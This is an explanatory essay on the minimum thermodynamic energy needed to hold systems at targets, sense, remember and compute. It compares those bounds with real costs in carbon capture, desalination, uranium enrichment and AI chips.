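If the particle is also unstable, with growth rate λ, the bound rises to λ + D/σ². For a loose target, the second term is negligible and the bound reduces to λ, the threshold in the data-rate theorem. If a spring instead pulls the particle back with relaxation time τ, the bound falls to D/σ² − 1/τ. This is zero when σ is the particle's width at thermal equilibrium on the spring, so holding it at that width takes no information, just as the crystal needs no controller.

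Keeping a system near a loose target can take very little information. A bacterium swimming towards food has to hold its heading while random collisions turn it, and Leighton and colleagues cite an estimate that bacteria steer with about a hundredth of a bit per second. Some species steer by occasionally reversing direction. Leighton and colleagues prove that at low information rates this is the best strategy for a cell that can sense only how directly it is heading up the food gradient, and not whether it is veering left or right.

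### The least power for holding a state

*Minimum energetic cost to maintain a target nonequilibrium state* (Horowitz, Zhou and England, 2017) calculates the energy needed to hold a system at a target, without assuming that anything measures the system. Horowitz, Zhou and England were interested in living cells, where proteins tend to clump together and stop working. Because the clumping never stops, other proteins, called chaperones, must continually pull the clumps apart, using the cell's fuel, ATP.

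In this model, a system jumps at random between states whose energies are fixed, and an outside source of energy drives additional jumps towards the target. The natural jumps continue regardless of the driving, and on average they dissipate free energy as long as the system is away from equilibrium. The driving has to replace this free energy, so the minimum power needed to hold a state is the rate at which the system's free energy would start to fall if the driving stopped.

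For a bit whose two states have the same energy, this is

power ≥ kT γ(2p − 1) ln[p/(1 − p)]

which is exactly kT times the information rate that Leighton and colleagues found. If such a bit flips 1,000 times a second at room temperature, keeping it right 99% of the time takes at least 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ watts.

When the permitted error ε is small, the minimum is approximately

power ≈ (kT/τ) ln(1/ε)

where τ is the average time before the system leaves the target by itself. A system that leaves twice as fast takes twice the power. Accuracy is much cheaper, since reducing the error from one in a thousand to one in a million also only doubles the power. The energy difference between the states matters when the permitted error is large, but hardly at all when it is small.

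Keeping a system at its target takes the least energy when the driven jumps that repair it are much faster than the natural jumps that damage it, because slower repair needs a stronger push to keep up with the damage. Erasing a bit, by contrast, takes the least energy when it is done slowly.

Horowitz and colleagues estimate the power needed to confine small proteins to a cube one micrometer across inside a cell, without a membrane. The minimum is 3kTD(2π/L)² per protein, where L is the side of the cube, so here too halving the width quadruples the power. With a diffusion constant D of 26 square micrometers per second, confining each protein takes roughly 100 molecules of ATP per second. This is between 1 and 100 times the heat that growing microbes release per protein, so a cell could hardly supply enough energy to confine many of its proteins this way.

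The bound assumes that the energies of the states are fixed. Otherwise, as Horowitz and colleagues point out, one could lower the energy of the target until it became the equilibrium state. This would take work once, and the system would then stay there without further work. They keep the energies fixed because this is how many biochemical processes operate.

### When does an information rate require energy?

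A controller with blank memory can delay erasing its records, but if it has to hold the target indefinitely, it must eventually erase old records as fast as new ones arrive.

Leighton and colleagues prove that a controller at temperature T that keeps a system at its target releases heat at a rate of at least kT times the passive entropy rate. The proof requires that the system and controller have reached a steady state together, that their present states include all of the controller's memory, and that the controller's actions depend only on its own state. A computer connected to a sensor meets the last condition, because it can respond to the system only through what it has stored. A spring attached to a particle doesn't, because its force depends directly on where the particle is. The spring pulls the particle back without recording anything, so it needn't release any heat.

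For the plywood sheet, 10.56 bits per second at kT ln 2 per bit come to 3 × 10⁻²⁰ watts at room temperature.

Ehrich, Still and Sivak (2022), in *Energetic cost of feedback control*, treat the controller as a physical object to work out more precisely which information requires energy. In their example, the controller is a trap that holds a microscopic particle. At regular intervals, the trap moves quickly to the particle's position, then stays almost still while the particle drifts. Moving the trap takes work in addition to any energy the particle gains or loses. In a steady state, the minimum additional work is kT per nat of information that goes out of date between moves.

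Suppose the trap's position contains 6 bits of information about the particle just after a move, but only 4 bits just before the next. The additional work is then at least 2kT ln 2 per move, or 5.7 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A controller that anticipates where the particle will be needs less work, because less of its information goes out of date. Ehrich and colleagues also describe a way to move the trap with the minimum work. The trap must respond so much faster than the particle that the move is slow for the trap but almost instantaneous for the particle.

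Cao and Feito note in *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) that successive readings of a slowly changing system partly repeat one another. The controller can therefore also save energy by compressing its records before erasing them.

### One-off and continuing costs

The minimum cost of reaching a narrow target grows with the logarithm of the factor by which the spread narrows, but the cost of holding the system there by feedback can grow much faster. The table compares the two for the half-micrometer bead, starting from a spread of one micrometer, with no spring to help hold it.

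| Width of the target | One-off minimum for reaching it | Continuing minimum for holding it by feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 100 nanometers | 2.3kT | 100kT per second |
| 10 nanometers | 4.6kT | 10,000kT per second |
| 1 nanometer | 6.9kT | 1,000,000kT per second |

At 100 nanometers, the cost of holding the bead overtakes the cost of getting it there after 23 milliseconds. At one nanometer, this takes 7 microseconds.

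A spring can hold the bead at its target without continuing work. If the bead starts at equilibrium on a weak spring, the operator can slowly stiffen the spring until thermal motion moves the bead by only a nanometer. This takes 6.9kT of work, the same as the one-off minimum in the table.

The difference between the two methods grows with time, because the minimum energy needed to correct errors is proportional to how long the target has to last, whereas the necessary height of the barrier grows only with the logarithm of that time. Suppose a bit flips about once a second, and someone wants to keep it for a million years with no more than a one in 100,000 chance of finding it wrong. Correcting it continually takes at least 11.5kT per second, or 1.5 microjoules over the whole period. For a terabyte of such bits, the minimum is 12 megajoules, about 3.3 kilowatt-hours. Raising the barrier around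 each bit from 21kT to 63kT makes the corrections unnecessary.

But barriers and springs aren't always an option. A clamp would hold the plywood sheet upright without any information, but a rocket in flight can't be clamped to anything. And a membrane could confine the proteins to their cube without using ATP, but it would also block other molecules that the cell needs to move in and out.

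## What does an agent pay to sense, remember and compute?

A controller that holds a system at its target is a simple agent, and it has to keep working for as long as the target matters. Bennett's reversible method lets a computer work out an answer with almost no dissipation, but the computer receives all its input at the start and stops when it has the answer. In *Reversible Agents* (1992), Robin Hanson asked what a robot with reversible hardware must still waste if it never stops and the world around it keeps changing. He identified four sources of waste, all measured in bits of entropy: reaching goals, measuring a changing world, running indefinitely in a finite memory, and exchanging messages. The robot releases at least kT ln 2 of heat for each bit it eventually erases.

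### Finding food and leaving the maze

Hanson's robot explores a maze of square cells. Grooves in the floor let it move and turn reversibly, and four rods detect the walls around it and record one bit each. The robot can write bits it no longer needs onto blank tape, which Hanson calls "entropic food" because it makes up for the entropy an agent produces elsewhere.

If the robot is certain that the maze contains food, it can find and eat it without wasting any bits. It records every measurement on the way in, then retraces its steps, undoing each measurement where it was made. Back at the start, it knows that it has eaten but not where. If there is only a 90% chance of food, the robot comes back knowing whether it found any, which is 0.47 bits of information on average.

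To avoid searching the same place again, a robot has to keep some record of where it ate. In a maze of 4,096 cells, recording the exact cell takes 12 bits, but recording only the quarter of the maze takes 2. Hanson draws the same distinction between what must be kept and what need not be, using a bridge as the example. If the finished bridge has less entropy than its materials, the builder has to use free energy to make up the difference and can't recover it without taking the bridge apart. The builder can recover what went into the scaffolding, because nobody needs the scaffolding once the bridge stands.

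Suppose instead that the robot's goal is to leave the maze. It can search for the exit, return to the start while clearing its memory of everything except the shortest route, and then follow that route out. If the route has ten junctions, each with two equally likely choices, the directions take up 10 bits. Hanson thought that to stay outside, the robot has to expend free energy for at least some of those bits.

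This seems too pessimistic for a fixed maze with a marked starting cell. The robot could go back in, work out the directions again, subtract them from the stored copy and retrace its steps to the exit, where it would arrive with an empty memory. But if the robot could have started in any of 1,024 unmarked cells, the directions also record which cell it started in, and nothing in the maze still does. Bringing the robot from any of those cells to a single exit removes 10 bits of entropy from its position, and that entropy must move into its memory or its surroundings.

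### Walls that move

If the walls sometimes jump to new places, the robot may return to find a wall where it recorded an opening, so it can't simply undo the measurement. In Hanson's analysis, the cost of clearing a record depends on how likely the recorded past seems, given what the robot knows or can observe now.

For example, suppose each possible wall is present half the time, and the robot looks again before erasing its record. It subtracts what it sees from what it recorded, which leaves a 0 for each possible wall that is unchanged and a 1 for each that has changed. The robot can then compress these digits before erasing them.

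| Chance that the wall has changed | Bits to erase per recorded wall |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1 |

Change is harmless if the robot can predict it. A robot that knew the whole maze and the exact law by which the walls moved could calculate their new positions and waste nothing. Hanson notes that, in practice, small uncertainties about the maze or its law soon grow into complete uncertainty.

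The robot could also undo its measurements sooner by running faster, but then it would lose more to friction. Hanson's better suggestion is to quickly turn short-lived details into a brief summary that stays true for longer. When the robot reaches a dead end, it undoes its measurements as it backs out and keeps only a label marking the path as a dead end. Once it has found that every path from a junction is a dead end, it replaces their labels with one for the junction. By the time it reaches its goal, it remembers a single route and a few labels. A label usually stays true for longer than the measurements behind it, because the walls along a path may move many times while the path remains a dead end.

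### Running indefinitely

Bennett's method needs more memory for longer computations, so an agent that never stops would eventually run out. Hanson solves this by applying the method for a fixed number of computing cycles, called a grand period, and erasing one register (a fixed-size block of memory) at the end of each period. One set of processors computes forward while another reverses earlier work, which lets the agent run at a steady speed. Before erasing the register, the agent compresses it as far as possible by comparing it with the oldest register it still holds.

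A longer grand period spreads this erasure over more cycles, but the agent also has to wait longer to undo its measurements. It has to store every observation a computation relied on until it has reversed that computation. These observations can take up more memory than the computation itself.

### Messages

Receiving a message from another agent is like making a measurement, except that the sender can help the receiver undo it. If the sender still remembers what it sent, the receiver can undo the message by, for example, handing back the tape it came on. If the sender has forgotten, the receiver has to do work to erase the message.

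In Hanson's solution, both agents keep copies of their messages and start their grand periods at about the same time, so they have to send and unsend each message only once. This works if messages arrive well before the period ends. A message that takes longer than a grand period to arrive always makes one of the two agents waste some bits. Measuring and correcting unpredictable clock drift also wastes a few bits. Hanson concludes that nearby agents can communicate with little waste.

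### Why measurement might dominate

Hanson uses a simple model to compare the remaining costs. Each register holds S bits, and a grand period lasts kⁿ cycles, where n is the number of levels in Bennett's method and k is the number of stages at each level. The machine has 2n processors, and each loses a fraction e of S to friction per cycle. Compression leaves a fraction q of the register to erase. The agent collects fS bits of observations per cycle, and a fraction c of them go out of date within the grand period.

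The example figures below assume a million-bit register, k = 4 and n = 5, so the grand period is 1,024 cycles. Compression leaves a tenth of the register, friction takes about one part in 100,000, and half of the 1,000 bits observed per cycle go out of date.

| Source of waste | Bits per cycle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | 2neS | 98 |
| Erasing a register each grand period | qS/kⁿ | 98 |
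| Observations that go out of date | cfS | 500 |

The agent would have to collect fewer than 200 bits per cycle to bring the last figure down to 98. It can reduce friction by running more slowly and erase less often by lengthening the grand period, but both give the world more time to change before the agent undoes its measurements. This is probably the best reason to expect measurement to dominate, as Hanson did for agents with a familiar interest in their surroundings.

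Hanson calls the analysis a preliminary survey and the model crude, and notes that nobody has shown that the design for running indefinitely is optimal. A better design could change the comparison, but some changes would still be unpredictable, so some loss from outdated records would remain.

### Memory that does not predict

In the maze, a wall with a 10% chance of having moved costs 0.47 bits because the record contains 1 bit about the old wall but only 0.53 bits about the present one. Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, derived a similar difference for any system in contact with a heat bath that responds to a changing signal. An example is a protein whose energy depends on the chemicals around it. At each step the signal changes, which does work on the system, and then the system adjusts. The average work dissipated while the signal changes is

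dissipated work = kT (I_mem − I_pred)

where I_mem is the mutual information, in nats, between the system's state and the current signal, and I_pred the mutual information between that state and the next signal. Still and colleagues call the difference "useless nostalgia". A system that holds an exact copy of a random binary signal, which has a 10% chance of changing at each step, dissipates 0.33kT per step in this way.

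The system may dissipate more while it adjusts, so over a whole process the nostalgia sets only a lower bound on dissipation. The same reasoning raises the Landauer bound, because the minimum heat now includes a contribution from the total nostalgia as well as from the entropy removed. A device with memory can therefore approach the original bound only if everything it remembers about the signal helps to predict it. A device with no memory of the signal has no nostalgia, so the result doesn't imply that every efficient system must predict.

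*Energetic advantages for quantum agents in online execution of complex strategies* (Thompson, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) finds the corresponding minimum for an agent that must respond to each input before seeing the next. In its example, Bob repeatedly asks Alice one of two yes-or-no questions, chosen at random. If he repeats his last question, she must repeat her answer; otherwise she must answer at random. Alice therefore has to remember the last question and answer, which takes 2 bits. This memory helps her only when Bob repeats the question, which he does half the time, so it contains 0.5 bits of information about the next exchange. The other 1.5 bits cause her to dissipate at least 1.5 kT ln 2 per answer, or 4.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature.

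This extra dissipation disappears if Alice can collect a very long series of questions before answering any. A quantum memory would reduce it to 0.5 kT ln 2 even if the questions and answers remained classical, because a single quantum bit can hold everything Alice needs to remember.

Still and colleagues assume that the system doesn't affect the signal, but an agent's actions usually affect what it observes next. *Information Thermodynamics of Agents* (Fiderer, Barth and colleagues, 2025) shows that in this case the most efficient agent may have to forget things that would help it predict. In the paper's simplest example, an agent and its environment take turns setting a single bit. If the agent sets it to 0, the environment returns 0. If the agent sets it to 1, the environment returns 0 or 1 at random.

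An agent can extract work by setting the bit to a random value, as in a slow erasure run backwards, but only if it keeps no record of the value. To predict the environment's response as well as possible, the agent has to remember what it did, so it can extract no net work. An agent that chooses 0 about 71% of the time and forgets each choice gains 0.27 kT ln 2 per round. Fiderer and colleagues consider only agents whose sole goal is to extract work and leave other goals to future research, so it isn't clear how often forgetting would help an agent trying to steer something.

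### Splitting the cost of control

The minimum energy that Ehrich and colleagues derived for running a feedback controller also depends on information that goes out of date. In their example of a trap that follows a microscopic particle, the controller can draw work from the particle's random motion, but less than the energy it needs to run. If the variance of its measurement error is a tenth of the particle's natural variance in the trap, and it measures every 0.3 relaxation times (the time the particle takes to settle in the trap), then by their formulas it gains 0.20kT per measurement but needs at least 0.81kT to update itself. Measuring three times as often increases the work gained over the same period by about 20%, but increases the minimum energy needed by about 80%.

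*Nonequilibrium energetics of sensing and actuation by a smart active particle* (Cocconi, Mahault and Piro, 2026) models a microscopic swimmer that moves at constant speed while random turning disturbs its heading. An internal sensor, represented by an arrow, tends to line up with the locally preferred direction, such as towards a food source, and the swimmer turns towards the arrow. The model separates the entropy produced by swimming, turning (actuation) and sensing.

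The entropy produced by swimming depends on the swimmer's speed and the noise, not on how well it steers. A fast sensor produces entropy at the same rate as information flows into it. This rate is zero when the preferred direction is the same everywhere, because the swimmer never needs a new reading. When the swimmer heads for a particular point, the preferred direction changes as it moves, so old readings become obsolete even in a static environment.

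In one of their examples, swimming produces 10k of entropy in the time random turning takes to change the swimmer's heading substantially. By their formula, a sensor accurate to about 6 degrees would produce another 44k in that time, even if the swimmer hardly responded to it. A swimmer that only needs to stay roughly near its target therefore does better with a much less accurate sensor. With the best choice of sensor, staying within a typical distance of about 12 run lengths adds only 0.33k to the entropy from swimming, where a run length is how far the swimmer travels before its heading changes substantially. Halving the distance doubles the addition to 0.67k. At the optimum, turning and sensing produce similar amounts of entropy, both small compared with swimming.

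A model without a separate sensor had predicted that halving the distance would quadruple the extra entropy. When the sensor is included, loose control produces more extra entropy, relative to tight control, than that model implied. Cocconi and colleagues find similar trade-offs for a swimmer that must stay inside a disc or follow a path.

### Can we measure intelligence in bits per joule?

Several recent proposals try to combine these costs into a single measure of how efficiently an intelligent system uses energy. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) proposes two, one for learning and one for control. The learning measure is the number of new bits an agent stores per joule about a chosen feature of its environment, such as the layout of a maze. The control measure uses *empowerment*, the most information an agent's actions can convey to its own later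 observations. If the maze robot could reliably produce any of 64 distinguishable readings within ten moves, its empowerment over those moves would be 6 bits.

Takahashi and Hayashi derive an upper limit of 1/(kT ln 2) bits learned per joule of heat for an agent that reuses its memory and ends each learning episode with the same entropy it had at the start. At room temperature, the limit is about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule. They suggest the same scale for control, but only as a point of comparison.

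They also calculate a practical score by comparing language models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The larger model could encode a billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text in 4.5 × 10⁸ fewer bits, and they estimate that training it took 4.4 × 10⁹ more joules. The score is therefore about 0.1 bits per joule. But it measures text compression, not bits learned, and would double if there were twice as much text, so we can't use it to judge how far the models are from the ceiling.

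Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, measures intelligence by a weighted score on a set of tasks and derives a minimum power for each point:

power ÷ intelligence ≥ F kT ln 2 / (ατ)

Here τ is the running time and F is how many times more energy the hardware uses than the Landauer bound requires. The result depends on α, the largest score that one irreversible operation can contribute. Perrier assumes this limit exists on the grounds that planning merges possible futures and overwrites memory. But Bennett's method can produce the same answers with far fewer irreversible operations, so α could be extremely large and the minimum power close to zero. Perrier acknowledges that it is unclear how generally the assumption holds.

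*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) defines intelligence as the work done towards a goal per nat of information the agent processes irreversibly, so it is measured in joules per nat rather than bits per joule. Fagan recovers the Landauer bound as a special case. The framework sets no universal upper limit on this ratio, but what the agent can sense limits how much work it can do towards its goal. The ratio also depends on what counts as part of the agent. If a crane's controller counts but its motor doesn't, the controller scores ten times higher when the crane lifts beams ten times heavier, even if it makes the same decisions.

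Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, objects that none of these measures counts only the information that is useful to the agent. Suppose a learner sees two random bits, only one of which matters for its task. Storing both bits gives it more information than storing only the relevant one, but no more useful information. Takahashi and Hayashi's test can partly avoid this problem, because whoever sets it up chooses which feature of the environment counts.

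All three proposals also depend on whether the energy account includes fresh memory. Takahashi and Hayashi prove this for their learning measure. An agent that receives a blank register from outside can slowly copy n random bits about its environment into it and release almost no heat, so the number of bits it learns per joule can exceed any limit. If the register previously held random bits, including the energy needed to blank it adds the missing n kT ln 2 to the account. They therefore recommend stating what the account includes and how fast the agent learns.

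The same supply of blank memory would let an agent avoid most irreversible operations. For the same task score, Perrier's lower bound would then fall towards zero, while Fagan's ratio would grow without limit and become undefined for a fully reversible agent. Hanson's robot can also explore a changing maze without erasing anything, as long as it keeps finding blank tape. Its exploration then appears to use no resources unless the tape is counted as one.

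## How do the minimum costs compare with the costs of real steering?

A shuffled deck of 52 cards can be in any of 52! (about 8 × 10⁶⁷) orders. Putting it into one chosen order removes log₂ 52! ≈ 226 bits of entropy. At 300 kelvin, doing this without knowing the starting order releases at least 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules of heat, about the energy of one photon of ultraviolet light. A human body uses about 100 joules per second, so someone who sorts the deck in two minutes uses 12,000 joules, or 2 × 10²² times the minimum. Lifting one card by one centimeter takes nearly 300 trillion times the minimum energy for sorting the whole deck.

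A mole of gas has 6 × 10²³ molecules and fills about 25 liters at atmospheric pressure. Confining every molecule to one half of the container removes one bit per molecule, which takes at least 1.7 kilojoules, about what a small electric kettle uses in a second.

The minimum energy per bit is the same for a deck of cards and for the gas, but the gas involves vastly more bits. If all eight billion people sorted a deck every second for a year, the minimum energy would total about 0.16 joules. The minimum is therefore trivial for arranging everyday objects, however exact the arrangement, and becomes substantial only when a target constrains huge numbers of molecules.

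### Separating molecules

Carbon dioxide makes up about 420 of every million molecules in the air. Each CO₂ molecule therefore has about 2,400 times as much room as it would have in pure CO₂ at the same pressure, and capturing it narrows its position by 11.2 bits. For a mole of CO₂ the minimum work is

RT ln(1/0.00042) = 19.4 kilojoules

where R is Boltzmann's constant times the number of molecules in a mole. Taylor, Marston and colleagues (2025), in *Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide Removal*, a report for the American Physical Society, give this minimum as 120 kilowatt-hours per metric ton. Capturing a billion tons a year removes about 1.5 × 10³⁸ bits and needs at least 14 gigawatts of continuous power. Fossil fuels add about 35 billion tons a year, and removing all of it would take at least 490 gigawatts, about 15% of the world's electricity generation in 2021.

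Taylor and colleagues estimate that most existing and proposed methods need at least three to ten times the minimum energy. Jia and Kirk (2026), in *The inconvenient truth about direct air capture*, give a higher figure of 1,500 to 3,000 kilowatt-hours for each ton captured and stored. That is 8 to 16 times the minimum, which rises to 190 kilowatt-hours when it includes compressing the gas for storage. The two estimates may differ partly because Taylor and colleagues count only the part of any supplied heat that could do work.

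Desalination comes about as close to its minimum. Seawater has an osmotic pressure of about 27 atmospheres, so pushing a cubic meter of fresh water out of it through a membrane takes at least 0.75 kilowatt-hours. Modern plants use 3 to 4 kilowatt-hours. A plant that extracts half the water can't avoid some of the excess, because the remaining brine gets saltier, which raises the minimum to about 1 kilowatt-hour.

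Uranium enrichment is much further from its minimum. Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, and many reactors need 4 to 5%. Producing a kilogram enriched to 4.5% takes at least about 650 joules, a small amount because the atoms end up only slightly less mixed than they began. Centrifuge plants use around 300 kilowatt-hours, more than a million times as much. The two isotopes differ in mass by about 1%, so each centrifuge separates them only a little, and the gas has to pass through many continuously spinning machines.

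Making computer chips involves both kinds of target. Suppose a square centimeter of chip holds ten billion transistors and each takes 1,000 bits to specify. The minimum energy for arranging the whole pattern is then 3 × 10⁻⁸ joules. The silicon underneath weighs about 0.2 grams, and removing impurities that make up 1% of its atoms takes at least about 1 joule. By this rough estimate, the minimum for purifying the silicon is 30 million times the minimum for arranging the transistors. A factory uses a kilowatt-hour or more per square centimeter, mostly to run furnaces, pumps, light sources and air conditioning.

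| Task | Minimum | Typical actual energy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting a deck of cards by hand | 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ J | 12,000 J | 2 × 10²² |
| One cubic meter of fresh water from the sea | 0.75 kWh | 3–4 kWh | 4–5 |
| One ton of CO₂ from the air | 120 kWh | 360–1,200 kWh or more | 3–10 or more |
| One kilogram of enriched uranium | 650 J | 300 kWh | over a million |
| One square centimeter of chip | about 1 J | 1 kWh or more | millions |

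For water and CO₂, real processes use only a small multiple of the minimum energy, which limits how much more efficient they can become. A capture plant that uses five times the minimum, for example, can become at most five times as efficient. Taylor and colleagues conclude that carbon removal can't follow a trend like Moore's law, in which the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years.

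The minimum for CO₂ applies only to processes that reuse their materials. Some silicate rocks bind CO₂ without any input of work because they are out of equilibrium with the air and lose free energy as they react. But this reaction takes geological ages unless someone grinds the rock into grains about 10 micrometers across, and the grinding can take more energy than any other step. Binding a ton of CO₂ also uses up roughly a ton of rock.

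### Why does price follow dilution?

In 1959 the chemical engineer Thomas Sherwood plotted the prices of materials against their dilution in their sources. On a Sherwood plot, price rises roughly in proportion to dilution, so a metal that is a thousand times rarer in its ore costs about a thousand times as much. The minimum work rises only with the logarithm of dilution. Making a source a thousand times more dilute adds ten bits per molecule, or 17 kilojoules per mole, to the minimum work, whatever the initial concentration.

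The difference probably arises because a real process has to handle everything that isn't the product. Getting a ton of gold from ore with one gram of gold per ton requires digging up, crushing and discarding a million tons of rock. Seawater contains about 3 parts per billion of uranium, so extracting a ton of uranium requires processing some 330 million tons of water. Pumping that water up ten meters would take roughly 100,000 times the minimum work needed to separate out the uranium.

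Air capture has the same problem on a smaller scale. Every mole of CO₂ comes with about 2,400 moles of other gases, and warming them all by one degree would take about 70 kilojoules, more than three times the minimum for the separation. Lackner, Brennan and colleagues (2012) conclude in *The urgency of the development of CO2 capture from ambient air* that heating, cooling or pressurizing the air would take too much energy, so a plant can only let the air flow past a sorbent, a material that binds CO₂. Even then, a significant amount of energy is lost to friction. Fans that maintain a pressure difference of only a thousandth of an atmosphere use 6.2 kilojoules per mole of CO₂ in the air, about a third of the minimum. Blowing the air through faster captures more CO₂ per hour but increases this loss.

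The sorbent also has to hold CO₂ tightly enough to catch it at low concentrations, and the capture plant then has to supply energy to release it. The required binding energy rises only with the logarithm of dilution. Since the plant regenerates only the sorbent, Lackner and colleagues expect this step to take only slightly more energy for air than for coal-plant exhaust. They argue that the Sherwood relationship is a pattern in existing industries, not a law of thermodynamics. Two of them hold shares in an air-capture company, but this argument doesn't depend on their optimism about prices.

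Exhaust gas from a coal plant is about 12% CO₂, nearly 300 times the concentration in air. According to *Direct air capture of CO2*, the minimum work is only about three times higher for air, but the surface in contact with the gas must be nearly 300 times larger. If price rose in proportion to dilution, capture from air would cost about $8,600 a ton, based on the $30 a ton that Lackner and colleagues cite as the low end of estimates for exhaust.

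The actual price is much lower than that, though still far above the thermodynamic minimum. In *Economic and energetic analysis of capturing CO2 from ambient air*, House, Baclig and colleagues (2011) used the performance of existing separation plants to predict that capture would cost around $1,000 per ton and take more than 400 kilojoules of work per mole, or about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per ton. Lackner (2023), in *Hope for CO2 air capture*, put the cost at the time above $500 per ton. Climeworks opened a larger plant in Iceland in 2024, and ASME's *Carbon Capture Costs Needs Reassessment, Engineers Say* cites reports that its cost is about $1,000 per ton. The 2011 forecast has held up well so far, and its energy figure falls within Jia and Kirk's range.

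Lackner estimates that energy and raw materials set a floor of $10 to $20 per ton, and expects mass production to bring the price closer to it, as it did for solar panels. At 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, the energy in Jia and Kirk's range would cost $180 to $360 per ton. Equipment and other expenses that thermodynamics doesn't limit therefore seem to make up much of the price, so there is probably more room to lower it than the energy figures suggest.

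### Energy per operation in computer chips

Modern AI uses energy mainly to multiply large arrays of numbers and add up the results. NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, says that a 100-megawatt data center with 40,000 of its 2026 Rubin chips can perform a peak of 2 × 10²¹ operations per second on 4-bit numbers, or 1.6 × 10²⁰ on 16-bit numbers. That is 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per 4-bit operation and 6 × 10⁻¹³ joules per 16-bit operation.

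Chips rarely work at their peak because they spend time and energy moving data. In *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, Sharma (2026) takes 10⁻¹² joules per operation as a realistic figure for 2026, which is about 350 million times the Landauer bound for one bit. Sharma warns that the comparison is rough because each operation involves many bits. If a 16-bit operation erases 16 bits, today's hardware uses about 20 million times the minimum energy.

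In *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026) break down energy use. The table compares their figures with the Landauer bound.

| Level | Energy (joules) | Multiple of kT ln 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit, at minimum | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 1 |
| One reliable switching event in conventional logic, at minimum | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 140 |
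| One switching event in a modern transistor | 3–5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 10,000–17,000 |
| One multiplication and addition, logic only | 10⁻¹³ to 5 × 10⁻¹² | 35 million to 1.7 billion |

A conventional chip represents a 1 by charging a wire and then throws the charge away, so all the energy of the signal becomes heat. That energy has to be about 100kT, well above the minimum, so that thermal noise almost never flips the signal. Transistors then use about 100 times more than this. The largest increase comes from the number of switching events, since one multiplication and addition takes thousands of them, and each also has to charge the wiring.

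Fetching the numbers from memory can take more energy than multiplying them. Mamaluy and colleagues estimate that whole systems use 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻¹⁰ joules per operation, with cooling and power conversion adding another 10 to 50%. NVIDIA's figures are much lower, probably because they are based on low-precision numbers and chips working at full capacity.

Better transistors alone therefore can't close much of the gap. Mamaluy and colleagues propose analog circuits that replace thousands of switching events with a few charge transfers, and they expect these circuits to use 100 to 10,000 times less energy than today's systems. Neural networks tolerate small random errors, so such circuits could operate below the 100kT margin. Progress in conventional chips has recently been uneven. By Sharma's figures, the Rubin chip uses more energy per 4-bit operation at peak than NVIDIA's 2024 B200 chip, and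 Rubin's gains come mainly from moving data more efficiently.

### The minimum for a neural network

Multiplying the Landauer bound by the number of operations doesn't give the minimum for running a neural network, because a different machine could get the same answer with fewer erasures. Tkachenko (2025), in *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference*, tried to find a minimum that applies to any machine. In each layer of a typical network, every artificial neuron adds up its weighted inputs, then passes on the total if it is positive and outputs zero if it isn't. The weighted sums need no minimum energy, since light passing through a suitable material could in principle compute them without loss. Tkachenko argued that the on-or-off step is irreversible and derived the bound

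energy ≥ 2 kT ln 2 × f × N

where N is the number of neurons and f is the fraction that switch from on to off between one input and the next. The factor of two allows for the neurons that switch on. For a million neurons with f at 10%, the bound is 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules.

Tkachenko has since replaced this result in *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks*, which finds that even the on-or-off step requires no minimum energy. The argument uses a hypothetical machine in which springs hold each neuron at the value set by the previous layer. For any input, exactly one arrangement leaves every spring relaxed, and that arrangement contains the network's answer. The machine's free energy in this arrangement is the same for every input, so changing the input slowly enough moves the springs to the new answer without any net work. The Landauer bound applies to memories with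 several stable states, such as the bead in its double well, so it doesn't apply to this machine, which has only one stable state for each input.

As with the bead, working faster takes more energy. The minimum energy is roughly kT per neuron in the widest layer when the machine runs as fast as it can while still giving correct answers. Using the weights takes no extra energy because they are built into the springs, whereas a digital chip has to multiply by each one.

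Tkachenko compares the energy needed to produce one token with a language model of 65 billion parameters.

| Machine | Energy per token (joules) |
|---|---|
| Current hardware | 1 |
| Digital chip at the Landauer bound, erasing 16 bits per operation | 10⁻⁸ |
| Ideal spring-like machine at its fastest useful speed | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| The same machine, infinitely slow | 0 |

Training is different because it changes the weights. This takes at least a few kT of energy per weight, no matter how slowly it is done, but for a model with 671 billion parameters the minimum is only about 10⁻⁸ joules for the whole training run.

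Tkachenko tested the theory by simulating a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. The work the network needed came within 4% of the theoretical minimum, and accuracy fell to chance when the machine ran too fast or used too little energy to stand out from thermal noise. Nobody has built such a machine at a useful scale. The analysis leaves out the attention mechanism that language models rely on, the energy needed to store the weights, and the electronics for getting data in and out.

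Estimates of how inefficient AI is can therefore differ enormously even when they start from similar figures for the hardware's energy use. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts current use at about 1.8 joules per token, close to Tkachenko's figure, but describes this as 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ times the thermodynamic limit. That limit is the minimum energy needed to erase about 6 to 60 bits per token, which might be enough to record the token but not to carry out the operations that choose it on a conventional chip. Current use is about 10⁸ times the minimum for those operations.

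### Reversible chips

Bennett's method lets a computer avoid erasing information, but a chip also has to avoid wasting energy in its wires and transistors. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* describes attempts to build a chip that does both. Engineers at MIT made prototypes in the 1990s. Interest faded after 2000, when ordinary chips were improving so fast that funders saw no need for an alternative. Interest revived as transistors approached their minimum size.

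Reversible chips change their voltages gradually and recover most of the energy in each signal. Faster voltage changes heat the wires more. In 2022 Hannah Earley calculated how this heat depends on speed. If the loss per operation is proportional to speed, a chip running at a tenth of the speed loses a tenth as much energy per operation. Ten such chips then do the same work as one fast chip for a tenth of the energy. This suits AI because many processors can work on parts of the same calculation at once.

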